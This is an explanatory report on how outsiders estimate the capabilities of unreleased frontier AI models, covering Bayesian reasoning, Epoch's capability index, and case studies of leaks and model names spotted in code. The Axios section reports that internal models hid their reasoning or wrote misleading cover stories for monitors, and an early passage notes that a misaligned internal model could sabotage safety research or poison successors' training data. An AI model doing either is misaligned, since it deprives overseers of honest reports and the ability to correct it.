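# How outsiders infer the capabilities of unreleased frontier AI models

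## What can outsiders learn about an unreleased model, and how should they weigh it?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta finish training a model some time before they release it. In the meantime, they test it and often use it for their own coding and research. Only a few invited outsiders can run the model during this period. Other journalists, researchers, investors, rival companies and governments have to judge it from indirect evidence: leaked documents, model names in app code, test models under invented names, staff hints, executives' claims, the size of data centres, outside test results, accidents, and legally required filings.

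The guesswork matters because some risks begin before release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that it may be especially hard to assess a developer's most advanced unreleased models and the damage their theft could cause. They add that if such a model is used for AI research and is misaligned or compromised, it could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors.

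### Terms

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any model has reached so far. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. After that, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A rumour that a company has a model "beyond the frontier" can therefore be out of date within two months, even if it was true at first.

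An unreleased model is a model, trained or still in training, that the public cannot use, even if its developer does. It need not be secret. For example, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before release, showing a large jump in cyber capabilities, and its staff had already used the model widely in the later stages of development, as Charnock and colleagues recount.

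Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code or doing research. Researchers disagree about which models the term covers. Stix and colleagues in 2025, and Kwon and Casper in 2026, reserved it for systems "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues include any model the developer gives privileged tasks (AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluations, safety research, upkeep of core infrastructure), even if customers can use the same model. They argue that a model's autonomy inside the company, and the controls on it, matter just as much when the model is also on sale.

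In the narrow sense of the term, news of an internal deployment means that the company has a model the public lacks. But company documents seem to use the broad sense, which also covers models the public can use, so the phrase alone is no evidence of a hidden model. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, and the model's system card has a section on internal deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through that section in his commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

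### Four questions about an unreleased model

A signal is anything outsiders can observe that is more likely under one account of an unreleased model than under another. Signals can help them judge whether the model exists, who developed it, when it will be released, and how capable it is.

If an unfamiliar model name appears in the code of a company's app, the model likely exists and probably belongs to that company. Engineers tend to add such names when they prepare a launch, so the name also gives a rough idea of timing. It reveals almost nothing about capability, because engineers would add the same line for a minor refresh as for a major advance. Most signals share this weakness because they are by-products of preparing a release, and the preparations are much the same whatever the model can do.

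Capability is also harder to determine than the other three, even in principle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of current systems "jagged": the same system may answer expert-level mathematics questions but fail to count the objects in a picture or recover from a simple error in a long piece of work. One impressive leaked demonstration is therefore poor evidence of a model's other abilities. The report adds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from letting a model use more computing power while it answers. An outsider who learned the exact size of a training run would still not know how capable the finished model will be.

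Comparisons between AI models leave much room for argument even when outsiders have full access to them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at about 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. Customers of both companies can test such a claim themselves, but when a model is unreleased, outsiders get at most the headline score.

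### The likelihood ratio

How far should a signal move an outsider's belief? The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule, and it depends on two probabilities: how often the signal would appear if the claim were true, and how often it would appear if the claim were false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. In terms of odds,

odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

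An outsider might start with a 20% belief that a certain developer has a model a full generation ahead of anything public. The numbers here are invented to show how the reasoning works. In 100 situations that look the same from outside, the developer would have the model in 20 and lack it in 80.

Now suppose outsiders see a vague hint that appears 90% of the time when such a model exists and 60% of the time when it does not. The hint would appear in 18 of the 20 true cases and 48 of the 80 false ones. Of those 66 cases, 18 are true, so the probability that the model exists rises from 20% to about 27%. The increase is small because the hint, although present in almost all true cases, is only 1.5 times as likely in a true case as in a false one.

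A rarer sign is much better evidence, even though it misses some real advances, because it seldom appears without one. Suppose outsiders see it in 60% of true cases and only 5% of false ones, which makes it 12 times as likely to appear when the advance is real. Out of 20 true cases and 80 false ones, they would see it in 12 true cases and 4 false ones, so seeing it should raise their belief from 20% to 75%.

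If the vague hint doesn't appear, the same arithmetic leaves only 2 true cases against 32 false ones, and the belief drops to about 6%. An outsider therefore learns more from the absence of the common hint than from its presence. This holds only if the hint appears in 90% of true cases, and a developer that deliberately suppresses hints would lower that figure.

Repeated hints should count separately only if they are independent. Three independent hints of the vague kind would raise the belief from 20% to about 46%, because their ratios multiply. Three accounts that repeat one original source count as a single hint, which raises the belief only to 27%. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether rumours about AI models are independent or share a source.

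The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate in practice because people remember the hint that came before a great model and forget the same hint before an ordinary one. Outsiders can estimate it by collecting past cases, including the duds, and counting. A signal's likelihood ratio also depends on the question. A new name in app code may have a very high ratio for "this company is about to launch a model" but a ratio close to 1 for "the model is a generation ahead".

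### The trend baseline

The natural source for a starting belief about an unreleased model's capability is the public rate of progress. If models improve steadily, and a developer's best internal model is some months ahead of the one it sells, then the internal model is better by that many months of progress. This expectation, formed before any leak, is the trend baseline.

To put a number on it one needs a scale, and the ECI is the most convenient. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all its benchmark results together. Each AI model gets a capability value, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score runs along an S-shaped curve:

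expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A benchmark can only distinguish models whose capability is near its difficulty, because weaker models score close to 0 and stronger ones close to 1. Some models have been tested on more than one benchmark, and these overlaps link easy old benchmarks to hard new ones, which puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch wants at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and outsiders rarely have that many for an unreleased model.

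Epoch AI estimates, from data as of 1 September 2026, that the best public score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. At 14 to 15 points a year, each month of lead corresponds to about 1.2 points, so an assumed lead of six months corresponds to about 7.

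When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If that relation still held, a developer with a six-month lead, or seven points, would already have a model that can complete tasks more than two and a half times as long as its public model can. A leak that the next model is "much better" therefore adds nothing unless it includes evidence of a larger gap.

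The table compares some recent record scores with Epoch's trend line, which Epoch fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026 and then extended. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on that model, and the score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend line at that date |
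|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | reported November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, a gain that took about 13 months. If that gap counts as a generation, then "a generation ahead" means about 10 points more than a six-month lead would produce. A signal has to support those extra points.

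Claude Fable 5.2 shows how imprecise the trend line is as a baseline. It scores about 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the usual rate, and is close to the upper edge of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for mid-November (164 to 174). Adding 7 points to the trend line gives an expected score of about 175 for the best unreleased model, hardly above Fable 5.2, which Anthropic already sells. Adding them to Fable 5.2's score gives 181. Both estimates are defensible, so a rumour of a model scoring anywhere between them should not be surprising. Measurement error widens the range further, since Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165 and all scores can shift a little when Epoch refits the index.

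The baseline also has to start from the developer's own released models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155 in August 2026, when the public record was about 162. An internal model six months ahead of it would have been about level with the best public model. A rumoured 7-point gain over a developer's last model would therefore have meant a new record if the developer already held the record, but only catching up if the developer was Meta.

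A leaked ECI score may come from a different version of the index. Anthropic keeps an internal version that draws mostly on private benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the entry *Epoch AI* in a public set of notes on AI evaluation. An internal "ECI of 165" therefore cannot go into the table above.

A more basic objection is that the index measures the wrong thing. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts from ECI scores and time horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real research. He cites OpenAI data showing that the length of real internal tasks its models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts implied. Epoch AI concedes part of this, saying that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose correctness is hard to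 verify. The index can also miss a specialist, since a model that excels in one field may get a low general score. An unreleased model with one dangerous skill could therefore score no higher than the trend predicts. The baseline is still a guide to benchmark results, which most leaks and claims are about, but 7 extra points don't translate into a known amount of extra useful work.

### The kinds of signal

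- Leaks: internal documents, or insiders' accounts, that reach the press or the public without the developer's consent.
- Names in code: unfamiliar model names in apps, in programming interfaces, or in trial versions that only some users see.
- Stealth models: models on public services under made-up names, for instance on comparison arenas, where users vote between two anonymous answers.
- Leaker accounts, staff hints and hiring: posts by people who claim inside knowledge, teasers from employees, and job advertisements.
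- Executives' claims: public statements about internal models, often cheap talk, which costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false.
- Chips, data centres and power deals: physical limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer can spend on a model.
- Pre-release evaluations: tests that an outside body runs on a model before the public can use it.
- Held-out benchmarks: tests whose questions developers never see, so that they cannot train a model on them.
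- Outside effects: accidents, break-ins or discoveries that trace back to a model nobody outside can use.
- Legal disclosures: what statutes and codes of practice oblige developers to report about models they keep inside.

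## How accurate were the leaks about Q*, Strawberry and Claude Mythos?

Leaks come from a company's own files or employees, so they should be among the better signals. Outsiders can check this by comparing old leaks with the models released afterwards. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024, is a good test case because reporters had been writing about it for ten months, first under the codename Q* and then Strawberry.

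### Q* and the disputed letter

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The two sources said the letter was one of a longer list of grievances behind the dismissal.

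One of them also described a project called Q* (pronounced Q-star), which some at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses that term for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The source said the model could solve some mathematical problems when given "vast computing resources". The problems were only at grade-school level, but the results had made the researchers very optimistic about the project's future.

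Reuters had not seen the letter, had no reply from the people who wrote it, and could not verify what Q* could do. The Verge soon contradicted the report, citing a single source who said that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress played no role in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a blog post comparing the two accounts, noted that they disagreed only about the letter, so either could be right whether or not OpenAI had made a breakthrough. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking gave the same denial in The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), and said it was unclear whether anyone had ever written the letter.

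There was better evidence that the project itself existed. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. As The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q* project* pointed out, he could have dismissed the story if somebody had made it up.

Other outlets also added to the story when they retold it. The Fortune article *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) said that the letter had told directors about Q* and its grade-school mathematics. Reuters attributed the mathematics claim to one anonymous person, and its sources did not specify which safety concerns the letter raised. A reader of both articles could easily have mistaken one piece of evidence for two.

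The mathematics was weak evidence of capability. OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4, which was already on sale, solved about 92% of a standard set of grade-school word problems. A project that led nowhere could have produced the same result as one that led to a new kind of model. Only the researchers' optimism suggested something bigger. That optimism was justified, since Q* led to o1, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked it at the time.

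### Strawberry, claim by claim

Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, from July 2024, had stronger sourcing. Reuters had seen a recent internal document in May that set out how OpenAI intended to use Strawberry models for research, and a person familiar with the matter explained the plan. According to the article, Strawberry was the new name for Q*. Two sources had also watched what OpenAI staff told them were Q* demonstrations, in which the system answered science and mathematics questions that no model then on sale could answer.

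OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, reported that the company had called it Strawberry internally, so the July claims can be checked. Two of them came true in other products. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, in January 2025, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025.

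| Claim in July 2024 | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry involves a special form of post-training, the stage that adapts a model after its initial training on very large datasets | One source | Correct. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason |
| It resembles STaR, a Stanford method from 2022 in which a model repeatedly creates its own training data | One source | Plausible. OpenAI said that training the model on its own reasoning worked better than having humans write it, but did not publish the full method |
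| It should browse the web autonomously to perform "deep research" | Document and a source | Not in o1, which could not browse at launch. Deep Research did this five months later |
| It should browse with the help of a "CUA", or computer-using agent | Document and a source | Not in o1. Operator ran on a model that OpenAI named Computer-Using Agent |
| It should carry out long tasks that require planning | Document | Partly testable. Deep Research could work on one question for up to half an hour, but Reuters did not know what length OpenAI had in mind |
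| OpenAI is about to release much better reasoning | Four people who had heard the company's pitches | Correct. The o1 preview came two months later |

None of the claims was false, but some were much stronger evidence than others. Every large developer was working on better reasoning in 2024, so a made-up story could easily have included that prediction. Someone inventing a story would have been much less likely to guess "deep research" and "CUA", two terms that OpenAI later used for real products. Such specific matches are good evidence that the document was genuine.

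Even so, an outsider who expected one model to do everything on the list would have been wrong about o1. The document described what OpenAI wanted from Strawberry, and the company delivered it in three separate products over seven months. Reuters had called the plan a work in progress and said it could not establish how close Strawberry was to release.

### Guesses about the method

The document explained what Strawberry was for but not how it worked, so outsiders tried to infer the method from the few leaked details. *The Q\* hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023), published two days after the first Reuters report, was one of the most detailed attempts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, started with the name. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, a Q-value estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. A\* is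 an algorithm for finding a path through a graph. Together, they suggested that OpenAI was using learned values to guide a search.

Lambert then looked for published methods that would fit, and settled on two. In the first, "tree of thoughts", a language model breaks a problem into steps, proposes several possible next steps at each point and explores the branches. The second, a process reward model, scores each step, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If a solution first goes wrong at step nine, a process reward identifies that step, and the language model can try again from there.

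He proposed that Q* scored the steps in such trees and then trained the language model on the results. This fitted the leak well, because researchers had mostly tested both methods on mathematics and similar reasoning problems, and using AI to score every step of tens of thousands of solutions would explain the "vast computing resources". OpenAI had itself published research on step-by-step rewards in May 2023.

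Lambert kept to this theory when o1 came out. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he argued partly from the price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (word fragments), as much as Anthropic had charged for its large Claude 3 Opus model at launch, and $60 per million output tokens. He thought o1 was no bigger than OpenAI's GPT-4o, so something other than size had to account for the extra computing power. He guessed that o1 wrote several candidates for each step and rated them before continuing. An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete.

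In December 2024 he argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, explaining how OpenAI could have built o1 without tree search or step-by-step rewards. The model would write one long chain of thought, and training would reward it when the final answer passed a check, for example when code passed its tests.

The main obstacle to this simpler account was an OpenAI chart in which o1's accuracy rose with the computing power it used to answer. The chart seemed to imply that OpenAI could control how much the model searched. Lambert showed that OpenAI could have produced the chart without such a control, by letting the model answer each question many times, sorting the answers by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. He wrote that in September he had tried to take OpenAI's communications at face value.

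In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its reasoning model, R1, that listed process rewards and a form of tree search among the company's unsuccessful attempts. With process rewards, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the scorer. Tree search was difficult because a text has an enormous number of possible continuations. Reinforcement learning with simple rewards, mainly for correct final answers, worked well enough for R1 to perform about as well as o1 on mathematics. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove the other methods unworkable. Its results show that a developer could reach o1's level in mathematics without the methods Lambert had inferred from the leak, but they do not establish what OpenAI did.

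His first theory was reasonable given the evidence, but mathematics problems and heavy use of computing power would be expected under either explanation, so those details could not distinguish between them. The second codename, Strawberry, contained no clue. Social media accounts had drawn attention to strawberries, and many people connected the name with a popular test that asks chatbots to count the letter r in "strawberry". OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the team had picked a random word and that the match was a coincidence (quoted in Willison, 2024).

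### The Claude Mythos drafts

In the Mythos case, outsiders could read what Anthropic itself had written. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), published by Fortune on 26 March 2026, explains how that happened. Anthropic kept its website material in a content management system that made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed the setting. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve unpublished files without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who examined the material for Fortune, counted close to 3,000 unpublished files, most of which appeared to be leftovers such as banners and logos. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the access after Fortune alerted it.

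The files included a draft blog post announcing a new model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the draft had two versions that differed only in the model's name, which was "Mythos" in the first and "Capybara" in the second. Both gave the same explanation for the name. The second version still had the old name in a subtitle, which announced that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos. Without that oversight, readers might have concluded that Anthropic had two new models.

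*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports the draft's claims about the model. Anthropic described it as larger and more intelligent than its Opus models, which had been its most powerful, with "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model" in cybersecurity, and that it expected a wave of models that would find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. The model was expensive to run, and Anthropic planned to offer it first to a small group of customers, especially those working on cyber defence.

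On the day of the leak, Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model, which it called "a step change" and its most capable so far. The draft was also right about the name and the cautious release, as Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to selected organisations in April. But the leak gave little early warning, because Anthropic had decided to use the model internally on 24 February, according to its system card, a month before outsiders learned that it existed.

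Anthropic wrote the draft as an advertisement, but investors treated it as news about the model's capabilities. On 27 March, the iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in security companies, fell 4.5%, and shares in Tenable, one of those companies, fell 9%, according to The Indian Express. The leak proved that Anthropic had written the draft, but it provided no independent evidence for the draft's claims about the model. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat release documents mainly as advertising to customers and investors. The same caution applies to drafts of those documents.

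Outside evidence later supported part of the cybersecurity claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of roughly 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. There was less public evidence on how well Mythos Preview could find flaws, although Epoch AI's Luke Emberson found a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities around the time of the release, according to the 8 July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

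If Claude Mythos was "far ahead of any other AI model", its lead did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos* argues that the two models were tied on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

Commentators disagreed about whether Mythos was also a leap in general ability. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, thought it was not. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he cited a graph by Ramez Naam on which Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong essay, argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and warns that this might be the start of a faster trend.

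The disagreement is partly about which trend to use. On its private version of the index, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line fitted to its own earlier models, or about five months of progress at the rate of those models. A model can be well above its developer's trend but close to the industry's if the developer was previously behind. The draft had compared Mythos mainly with Opus 4.6, so "dramatically higher scores" could be true even if the industry's rate of progress had not changed.

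The fear of a faster trend has less support. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend line. This fits Zvi Mowshowitz's view in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, though he thought the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. The draft had said that the model was larger, which did more to explain its performance than the superlatives in the draft.

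### What became of "Spud"

In the same week, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had finished pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on a model codenamed "Spud". The report drew on what Altman had told employees. According to a blog post by the consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026), he told them on 24 March that Spud was a "very strong model" that could "really accelerate the economy" and would be ready in "a few weeks".

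Thirty days later, OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), so Altman's forecast of the date was about right. Some commentators had doubted that a model could be released within a month of finishing pre-training, and wondered whether Spud was a different, larger model still to come.

His description of it as "very strong" was harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 arrived six weeks after GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) presented it as an example of continuous, incremental improvement. The Pro version was two points above the ECI trend line, which is less than two months of progress. That made it one of the best models in the world, so the description was accurate. But anyone who had expected a model on the trend line would have been almost exactly right without the leak.

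### The Axios report of November 2026

Axios published the most alarming of these reports, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), on 24 November 2026. It relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had models "far more powerful" than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

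The sources said that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or had written a misleading "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. Employees were reportedly debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills also said that the internal models had not yet reached the point of far surpassing humans in virtually every field.

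Neither company's published answer addressed the size of the gap, so both answers are compatible with either a very large lead or an ordinary one. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model in-house does not by itself make it safe, and that the company might delay or withhold its work even at its own expense. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow more security work.

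The article gives no benchmark scores or success rates for the unreleased models, and no figures for how often a model hid its reasoning. It points to public achievements by unreleased models, including mathematical proofs, but these don't show how far ahead the models are in general. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees who accused executives of putting profit first are anonymous. Within a day, members of Congress were calling for oversight based on the report.

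With this many sources, the debate inside the companies is very likely real, but their number is weaker evidence about the models. Colleagues talk to each other, attend the same meetings and read the same internal results, so their opinions are not two dozen independent observations. A source can also be familiar with the debate without having tested the model under discussion.

Insiders might also call any good successor "far more powerful". Anthropic called Mythos a step change and Altman called Spud very strong, but both turned out to be near the trend on the public ECI. So many employees being willing to argue against releasing their own companies' products is more unusual. It should raise an outsider's estimate of how dangerous the staff believe these models are and, to a lesser extent, of how capable the models are. The claims about hidden reasoning may prove the most useful part of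 the report, because the companies or outside testers could later confirm or refute them with figures.

### Documents, demonstrations and opinions

The leaked documents had the best record in these cases, at least on names and plans. Employees need accurate plans to coordinate their work, and whoever drafts a launch announcement has to know what the company intends to launch. But plans can change, and o1 launched without the planned web browser. A draft announcement is also more likely than an internal research plan to exaggerate a model's abilities, because its purpose is to promote the model.

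Unlike a plan, a demonstration is evidence that a system has already done a task. The people who described the Q* demonstrations to Reuters were right that OpenAI had a system that could answer harder questions than public models could. But a company chooses what to show, and viewers rarely know how many attempts failed, so a demonstration is better evidence that a model can do something than that it does so reliably. Viewers may not even know which system they are watching. Reuters's sources had only the word of OpenAI staff that they were seeing Q*, and when Bloomberg reported another demonstration at a staff meeting in July 2024, Reuters could not determine whether it involved Strawberry.

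Leaked opinions were the least reliable evidence of capability, but they had some value. The researchers who were excited about Q* had recognised an important method almost a year before the public saw it. The same reporting included a suggestion that it might threaten humanity, and an outsider in 2023 could not tell which opinion to believe. More sources would have helped establish what OpenAI's staff thought, but only a test result or a description of what the model had done could have shown whether they were right.

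This record probably makes leaks look more accurate than they are. Q*, Strawberry, Mythos and Spud are famous partly because each led to a real product, and a leak about a project that the company later dropped would attract little attention.

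## What do model names found in app code, API endpoints and A/B tests show?

AI companies themselves publish the names of unreleased models, usually by accident, in app code, cloud model lists, public code repositories and error messages. People who find these names can often show others where to look, which nobody could do with the disputed letter about Q*.

### Why names appear before a release

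Software companies often install a new feature in their app before they turn it on. The code contains a switch, called a feature flag or gate, that the company controls from its own servers. The company can turn the feature on for 1% of users, watch for problems and turn it off again without sending out a new version. Statsig sells tools for this. In its *Test, launch and optimize your AI products*, an engineering manager for ChatGPT credits them with speeding up releases. But every user's browser or phone has to download the code, which may include menu labels that nobody is supposed to see yet.

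Cloud services also have to prepare for a model's release. Google Cloud customers can use Anthropic's models through Vertex AI, so Google needs to set up a new Claude model before launch day.

Engineers sometimes reveal the names of unreleased models in public code repositories. Anyone can read the changes that OpenAI's staff propose to Codex, the company's coding agent. On 27 February 2026, an engineer proposed that a Codex tool should pass on images at full resolution if the model was "GPT-5.4 or newer". OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.4. Screenshots published by PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, show that the line was changed within hours to "gpt-5.3-codex or newer". Another proposal soon afterwards contained a command to switch on a fast mode for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI released the model on 5 March.

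Companies test new models on customers through A/B tests, in which one group of users gets the current model, another gets the candidate, and the company compares the results. Most users never learn which group they are in, but an error message can reveal it. In 2024, an error message tied the anonymous model gpt2-chatbot to OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* reported a message containing the name "gpt-5.4-ab-arm1-1020-1p-codexswic-ev3", in which "ab" and "arm1" probably refer to an A/B test and one of its groups. The writer was not yet convinced that he was using a new model.

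### How trackers find them

The basic method is to download each new version of an app and compare it with the previous one. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) does this for ChatGPT's website, and on 11 August 2026 it compared two versions two hours apart. Some of the new flags had readable names, such as "execution_enabled". Others appeared only as numbers because the software had scrambled their names. In June, Tech Dev Notes suggested that one such flag controlled "an unreleased model or UI variant", so it may only have changed the interface.

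On 10 April 2025, the engineer Tibor Blaho, one of the best-known people doing this work, found the names "o3", "o4-mini" and "o4-mini-high" in a new version of the ChatGPT site. TestingCatalog confirmed the find, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini six days later.

TestingCatalog is a news site that Alexey Shabanov runs from Berlin. It began in 2014 as a community of Android app testers. According to its *About us* page, it monitors public app versions, documentation and finds from readers, and labels its reports as confirmed, rolling out, testing, rumour or analysis. People who repost a screenshot often leave out these labels.

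Outsiders can request an unreleased model from a cloud service and look at the error. Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026) describes such a test. Around 1 February 2026, a screenshot of a Vertex AI error log containing the name "claude-sonnet-5@20260203" spread on X. A developer then requested several models from Google's servers. He got error 404 (nothing exists at that address) for an invented model, "claude-sonnet-99", and error 403 (access is forbidden) for "claude-sonnet-5".

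The invented name makes this much better evidence than the screenshot alone, because it rules out the possibility that the server returns 403 for every name. A request for Claude Opus 4.6 also returned a 403, and Anthropic released that model on 5 February. But one invented name is a weak control, because the server could return 403 for any name that fits a certain pattern. A tester should also try more plausible names, such as "claude-sonnet-6".

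### Ten sightings and their lead times

The table lists ten sightings from 2025 and 2026. Trackers or journalists chose to write up each one, and it was possible to establish when the name appeared and what followed, so the ten are not a random sample. Two rest on weaker sources, Aixploria's *GPT-5.6 Spotted in Codex Logs* and a blog post by the vendor CometAPI (2026).

Most of the release dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its system card for GPT-5.4 and its *Model Release Notes*, and from Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* and its pages for the Claude models. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from Goldman.

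| Name | Where and when seen | Reported by | Release | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o4-mini, o4-mini-high | ChatGPT site, 10 April 2025 | TestingCatalog | 16 April 2025, names matched | 6 days |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Repository of Google's Gemini CLI tool, by 17 July 2025 | TestingCatalog | 18 November 2025, as Gemini 3 Pro | At least 124 days |
| o3-alpha-responses-2025-07-17 | Public test site, 18 July 2025 | TestingCatalog | Never under this name | None |
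| gpt-5-reasoning-alpha-2025-07-13 | Repository of a biosecurity benchmark, 19 July 2025 | TestingCatalog | 7 August 2025, as GPT-5 | 19 days |
| gemini-3-pro-preview-11-2025 | Vertex AI, 5 November 2025 | TestingCatalog | 18 November 2025, without the date | 13 days |
| claude-sonnet-5@20260203 | Vertex AI error log, about 1 February 2026 | Intelligibberish | 17 February 2026, reportedly as Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 days |
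| GPT-5.4 | Codex repository, 27 February 2026 | PiunikaWeb | 5 March 2026, name matched | 6 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex model menu, 22 April 2026 | PiunikaWeb | 23 April 2026, name matched | 1 day |
| gpt-5.6 | Codex routing log, 14 May 2026 | Aixploria | 9 July 2026, as GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 days |
| claude-sonnet-5 | Anthropic configuration files and partner platforms, 22 June 2026 | CometAPI | 30 June 2026, name matched | 8 days |

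The nine names that were followed by a release appeared a median of 13 days beforehand. The median is still 13 days if the February sighting of Sonnet 5 referred to the model Anthropic released under that name in June. Earlier sightings may have gone unnoticed, which would make the true lead times longer. Aixploria, for example, claims that GPT-5.5 appeared in Codex logs 10 to 14 days before its release.

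How long before release a name appears seems to depend on where it appears. Names in menus, apps and cloud services, where customers choose a model, appeared 1 to 16 days before the release. Names in repositories and logs appeared anywhere from 6 days to four months before it. This makes sense, since engineers can write code for a future model long before anyone has settled on a launch date, but they have little reason to add the model to a customer menu until the launch is near. With only nine cases, the pattern could be due to chance.

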